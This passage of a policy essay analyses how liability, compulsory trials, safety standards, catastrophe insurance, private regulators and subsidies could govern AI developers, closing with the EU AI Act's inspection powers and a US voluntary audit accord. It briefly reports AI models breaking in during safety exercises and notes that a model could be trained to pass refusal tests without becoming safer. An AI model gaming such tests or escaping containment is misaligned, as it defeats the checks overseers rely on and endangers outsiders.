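Officials need less foresight to apply liability than to apply most other rules, because a court considers an accident that has already happened. Bryan and Teodoridis note that in economic theory, liability is mostly preferable to restrictions set in advance when a technology could develop in many directions.

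Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, work out when liability is enough. In their model, a developer first decides how much its algorithm will differ from existing ones. More novel algorithms are worth more to buyers, but their harm to society is harder to predict. The developer can then sell to everyone at once, or test the algorithm on a small group first, which reveals the harm but delays most of the sales. The developer bears the same harm as any other member of the public, but ignores the harm to everyone else.

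Suppose buyers pay $100 million for the product, which is what it is worth to them, and a million people, including the developer, would share the harm equally. Society would want a test if the expected harm was more than $100 a person. The developer would skip the test unless it expected to lose $100 million itself. Even if a test showed that the product would do $150 of harm to each person, or $150 million in all, the developer would keep selling it.

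A regulator that can order tests and refuse approval could stop that sale. But approval alone is not enough in this model, because the developer still chooses the design. Suppose one design would earn 60 and cause 5 in harm to outsiders, while a more novel one would earn 100 and cause 90 in harm. The regulator would approve both, since each does more good than harm. The developer would choose the second to earn 100, although society would gain 55 from the first and only 10 from the second. In Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI* (2024), Rebelo describes this as an incentive to "swing for the fences".

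If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would keep 55 from the first design and 10 from the second, so it would choose the first. Full liability corrects the developer's decisions about design, testing and release at once. It stops working when the developer cannot pay in full. Guerreiro and colleagues model this by capping the payment at the product's revenue. Suppose a product earns 100 and has a 10% chance of doing 2,000 of harm. The expected harm is 200, so nobody should release it untested. But with the cap, the developer expects to pay only 10, so it releases the product.

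Once a test has shown that the product is harmful, the cap no longer matters, because the developer would have to hand over all 100 in revenue and would gain nothing by selling. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend combining compulsory testing with liability, which comes close to the best outcome even when developers can't pay for all the harm they cause. Rebelo would exempt products that barely differ from existing ones, because he says testing them all would be like running a new clinical trial when an aspirin pill changes colour.

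The recommendation depends on how much of a product's harm a test can reveal. In the 2023 model, a trial on a tiny group reveals all of it. That may be nearly true of a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, but a small trial is unlikely to reveal a one-in-a-hundred catastrophe, or a danger that arises only when millions of people use the product.

### When developers and regulators disagree

Liability also works only if developers expect to pay. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model this in a new version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They assume that developers are more optimistic than society about the risks and that officials cannot tell how optimistic each developer is. A developer certain that its product is harmless will ignore even unlimited liability.

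Officials could instead charge a tax in advance, based on their own estimate of the harm. Even an optimistic developer would have to pay it. It would be harder to get the right number of people to try the product first. An optimistic developer expects the trial to go well and lead to a profitable release, so it overvalues the trial and wants too many users in it. To correct this, officials would have to tax optimists more than pessimists, but then every developer would claim to be pessimistic to lower its tax.

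So in this version of the model, developers skip limited trials that society would want, and when they do hold one, they expose too many people to the product.

Guerreiro and colleagues show that a regulator can correct both problems without knowing what developers believe. The regulator limits the trial to a set number of users, studies the results, and then either approves the product for everyone or withdraws it. Every developer wants a larger trial than the limit allows, so they all choose the largest one permitted. A tax could achieve the same result only by acting as a limit itself, confiscating the revenue of any developer that exceeded the permitted number of users.

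In the 2026 version, testing and approval reach the best outcome without any liability. This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because the 2026 model no longer lets the developer choose how novel its product will be. Real developers do choose, so it makes sense to keep liability alongside approval.

Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by society's beliefs about risk, which the regulator shares. Their proof therefore should not reassure someone who thinks the developers' optimism is justified, because in that case the regulator will delay or block good products.

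Limited trials are already common elsewhere. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them for financial products in 2015, calling them regulatory sandboxes, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the idea. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 was similar, so a developer that is worried enough will sometimes hold a trial without being required to.

Trials don't help if nobody can undo the first release. In that case, Guerreiro and colleagues would have the regulator allow only products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights could avoid this all-or-nothing decision by first offering the model only on its own servers, where the developer can still switch it off.

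The case for testing is stronger when users overlook harm to themselves. For example, relying on a chatbot may weaken people's memory without their noticing. Users who recognised the danger would pay less, which would make the developer more cautious. When users overlook it, the developer can charge full price and has less reason to test.

### How strict a standard can be

Suppose officials require the developer in the worked example to spend a minimum amount on precautions. The total cost is again the spending on precautions plus the expected harm.

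| Required spending | Remaining risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 510 |
| 30 | 2.5% | 280 |
| 90 | 1% | 190 |
| 240 | 0.4% | 280 |
| 490 | 0.2% | 510 |

With damages alone, the company would spend 10, so any standard between 10 and 490 would lower the total cost. Even a standard of 450, five times the ideal 90, would help somewhat. If fear for its reputation already leads the company to spend 30, the total is 280, and only a standard between 30 and 240 would lower it.

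Reputation also reduces the most that a standard could save, from 320 to 90. A rule that cost 100 per release to administer would be well worth having in the first case but would cost more than it saved in the second. Defenders of the reputation reply can therefore argue that the remaining gap is too small to justify the cost of a rule, without having to show that reputation closes it completely.

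These ranges assume that officials estimate the harm correctly. If an accident would do only 1,000 of harm instead of 10,000, a company facing 400 in damages would still spend 10, at a total cost of 60. Only a standard between 10 and 40 would lower that total. A standard of 90, the ideal for the larger harm, would raise it to 100.

A standard that is too strict can also stop a good product. If a release earned the company 300 and benefited nobody else, the company would go ahead under a standard of 90, and society would be 110 better off. The company would cancel the same release under a standard of 490.

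Spending is easy to count but a poor measure of safety. Suppose the company spends the required 90, but only 30 of it goes on precautions that work. The total cost is then 340, which is lower than 510 but higher than the 280 that would have resulted from reputation without a rule.

Officials can avoid some of this waste by requiring results instead. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a Chinese standard for generative AI that requires developers to maintain banks of test questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Hadfield and Clark add that nobody yet knows how the standard will affect the systems' quality and cost. A developer could train a model to pass the test without making it much safer, just as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests.

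### Compulsory insurance

A company that could not pay for a catastrophe can still pay an insurance premium that reflects the catastrophe's expected cost. Suppose the developer is strictly liable for all 10,000 of harm and must insure all of it. If the insurer charges the expected harm and can observe the precautions, each dollar the company spends on safety lowers its premium by as much as it lowers the expected harm to society. The company therefore spends the ideal 90 on safety and pays a premium of 100.

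If the insurer cannot observe a company's precautions, the premium is the same however careful the company is. Unless the company also fears for its reputation, it then spends nothing on precautions, and the total cost is 1,000. An uninsured company worth 2,500 would instead spend 40, for a total cost of 240. Because the insurer would have to charge a premium of 1,000, insurance would still stop any release that earned less than that.

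The law also has to make the company responsible for the harm. If a court would award only 400, a liability insurer will base its premium on no more than 400, and the company will keep spending 10.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, proposes requiring insurance only from the few frontier developers and only for named catastrophes. Each developer would need cover of about $2 billion or more, and the insurer could not exclude causes such as attacks on critical infrastructure or biological weapons. The insurer would need a high financial rating and could not be a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Otherwise the largest developers would insure themselves.

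By the formula in the worked example, such a policy would be useful even though it covered only a fifth of the harm. A strictly liable company worth 2,500 would now take 4,500 of the harm into account: the 2,000 reflected in its premium and the 2,500 it could still lose. It would spend about 57 on safety instead of 40, and the total cost would fall from 240 to about 206.

Trout contrasts this with a broad mandate requiring many companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Insurers would compete for the new business, charge too little while they waited for claims, and exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it. They would do little to reduce the risk. Insurers give larger policies much more attention. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear power plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts its premiums based on what it finds. In the studies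 of environmental insurance that Trout reviews, companies sometimes become less careful when they are insured against frequent, small pollution, but seem to become more careful when the insurance covers catastrophic pollution.

He thinks the largest companies could pay as much as insurers would cover, so his case rests mainly on reasons other than companies being unable to pay. An insurer would give an overconfident founder an outside estimate of the danger. And if one insurer covered all the leading developers, it would benefit from safety research no matter which of them used it, so it would have more reason to fund that research than any single developer has.

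Such an insurer would be hard to find. Based on conversations in the industry, Trout expects insurers to charge 6% to 10% of the limit for cover of a few hundred million dollars, and most to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. He would encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they failed to agree, he would have the government force insurers to provide the cover jointly.

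Pricing is another problem, because insurers have no record of AI catastrophes. Trout points out that they can refuse cover to companies that lack basic protections, as cyber insurers do with customers who don't use multi-factor authentication. Even a crude premium based on the size of a developer's operations would discourage some dangerous releases, though it would do little to make the others safer. Insurers have priced dangers they knew about, such as nuclear accidents, fairly well, but they suffered ruinous losses from those they had not considered, such as the September 11 attacks.

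Liability law also limits what an insurer will try to prevent. Insurance does little about harms that are slow and diffuse, that nobody can trace, or that appear decades later. An insurer can also cut its costs by helping a customer win in court rather than by making the customer's product safer. Trout thinks strict liability reduces this incentive, since it leaves less to argue about.

### Private regulators

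In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2019) propose that the government set the goals of regulation and private firms compete to find the methods. The government would set a result, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators. Every self-driving car company would have to hire one, but could switch to another. The private regulator might monitor the cars' data, order changes or impose fines. It would try to win customers by being cheaper or easier to work with, but would lose its licence if its customers' cars had too many accidents.

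Private regulators are attractive because they could raise money from investors and recruit engineers whom governments struggle to hire. Hadfield and Clark also see them as a way to keep decisions about values with elected governments, which they think rely too heavily on industry bodies to write technical standards.

The government must be able to tell whether the private regulators are succeeding. It could do this fairly quickly for car accidents or fraudulent bank transactions, but not for catastrophes. Suppose a lax regulator lets its customers run a 5% risk of catastrophe with each release, when the government's limit is 1%. After ten releases, there would still be a 60% chance that no catastrophe had happened. An insurer in the same position would at least stand to lose its own money.

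Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that two or three AI companies would be too few to support a competitive market in regulators. Private regulators might also please their customers by helping them evade the government's goals. They cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX as warnings. They are more encouraged by the private certification of medical devices and Britain's regulation of lawyers. A market in regulators seems better suited to the many businesses that use AI than to the few that build the most powerful models.

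### Paying for shared research

Subsidies avoid many of these difficulties, because officials who pay for safety research don't have to judge any particular release. In the earlier example, five companies could together save $20 million by using a method that cost $10 million to develop, but none would develop it alone. A government that paid the $10 million and published the method would leave the public better off without slowing any company down.

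Cheaper precautions also help when a company has weak incentives. Suppose research halves the cost of precautions in the worked example, so that the first halving of the risk costs 5 instead of 10. A company facing 400 in damages would spend slightly less than before, about 9, but the risk would fall from 5% to 3.5% and the total cost from 510 to about 363. The best possible total with these cheaper precautions would be about 136. Research alone can therefore help a good deal, but companies would still not have enough reason to use the results.

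Bryan and Teodoridis think that safety and other basic advances may be easier to encourage outside the private sector. They favour partnerships between universities and companies, partly because these would produce the information that future regulators will need. They warn that academics also respond to incentives, such as grants for particular topics, so public money won't always go to the most useful questions.

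### The case against regulating

The drawbacks of regulation are easy to miss because nobody sees the products it prevents. Bryan and Teodoridis begin with the fact that inventors receive only part of the value they create. If a developer pays for all the harm its product does but earns only a small share of the benefit, it will innovate too little. This is a good objection to liability as well as to standards. Governments can partly answer it by subsidising useful research and by counting benefits to outsiders when they set how strict a rule is. They can rarely measure those benefits well, so some loss of innovation is still likely.

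Officials may also regulate the wrong thing. The European Union's first proposal for an AI law, in 2021, ran to more than 100 pages without mentioning large language models or generative AI. Bryan and Teodoridis describe a more lasting mistake in nuclear power. Researchers explored dozens of reactor designs in the 1950s, but by 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts". The light-water reactor came to dominate the industry worldwide, although many experts at the time did not consider it the safest or most efficient design. A limit on the size of AI models could have a similar effect if, as some evidence suggests, more complex models are easier to control.

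These examples support rules that specify results instead of designs and that officials can revise quickly. A limited trial also produces information that regulators lack. But officials can't always wait for more information, because a catastrophe may be the first evidence of the risk. Bryan and Teodoridis themselves accept advance restrictions for harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable. They cite work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman suggesting that, when harms may be irreversible, a government might keep AI out of high-risk sectors such as nuclear plants until it has proved safe elsewhere.

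Established companies may also capture the regulator, which means getting it to bend the rules in their favour. They can do this by lobbying, by hiring officials, or by being the source of information officials depend on. Even a rule written without their influence can favour large companies. A standard that requires $90 million of precautions costs a company with 20 million users $4.50 per user, and a company with 4 million users $22.50 per user. Applying the rule only to models that could cause a catastrophe would spare most small companies. It would not stop large companies from capturing the regulator, and no proposal considered here would fully prevent that.

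Finally, a rule can displace better private efforts. A minimum standard of 20 would not affect a company that already spends 30 to protect its reputation. But if courts and customers treated compliance as proof that the company had been careful enough, the company could safely cut its spending to 20, and the total cost would rise from 280 to 353. Lawmakers can avoid this by stating that compliance is no defence in court, though they can't stop customers from being too easily reassured.

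Public and private efforts can also support each other. Trout notes that the threat of government action has made industries regulate themselves more seriously, and that insurers promoted the airbag before governments required it. But he worries that successful private regulation could leave governments without expertise of their own.

### Europe's powers and America's audits

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine the companies that provide them, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers come from the EU's AI Act. After ChatGPT came out, lawmakers revised the Act to cover this kind of model, which the 2021 proposal had missed.

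The fines are large enough to matter to a leading developer. In the worked example, a company facing 400 in damages would save 64 by ignoring a standard of 90. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, and a fine of 3% of that would be about $1 billion. Even a 10% chance of such a fine would outweigh a saving of $64 million. For a start-up with little revenue, the maximum fine is €15 million, which is too small to outweigh that saving. The threat of losing European sales therefore has to provide more of the deterrent.

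The power to inspect models also suits a market in which buyers and officials know much less than developers. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before a release, so it can act on a dangerous model only after discovering the danger. Europe therefore has something like the second stage of the process that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. The Act provides for sandboxes, but it does not make the first stage compulsory for these models. Restricting sales would also achieve little once a model's weights were public.

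The first test may concern the break-ins by AI models during safety exercises. On December 4, 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Next Web reported that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such exercises. If they are right, the law misses a danger that arises before release and falls on outsiders, and reputation is also a weak safeguard against it. An investigation could still inform customers, even without a fine.

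The American arrangement relies on companies' consent. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

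Outside audits are a sensible remedy when buyers cannot judge safety themselves, if the auditors publish enough for buyers to compare companies. The timetable is a weakness because the companies are to hire their auditors before the standards exist. An auditor that depends on fees from the company it audits also has a reason to be lenient, as the credit-rating agencies did.

The accord might do more to slow a race between the companies. In the model by Choi and colleagues, two companies may both wait to release a product if each trusts the other to wait, and a credible audit could provide some of that trust. But the six signatories do not include Moonshot or any other Chinese developer, so each signatory still has rivals that might not wait.

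The audits are a weak remedy for catastrophic harm to strangers. They don't make a company pay for any more of the harm, and customers who are in no danger may ignore a bad report. If an auditor found a serious fault and the company released the model anyway, a voluntary accord would give officials no legal power to stop the release.
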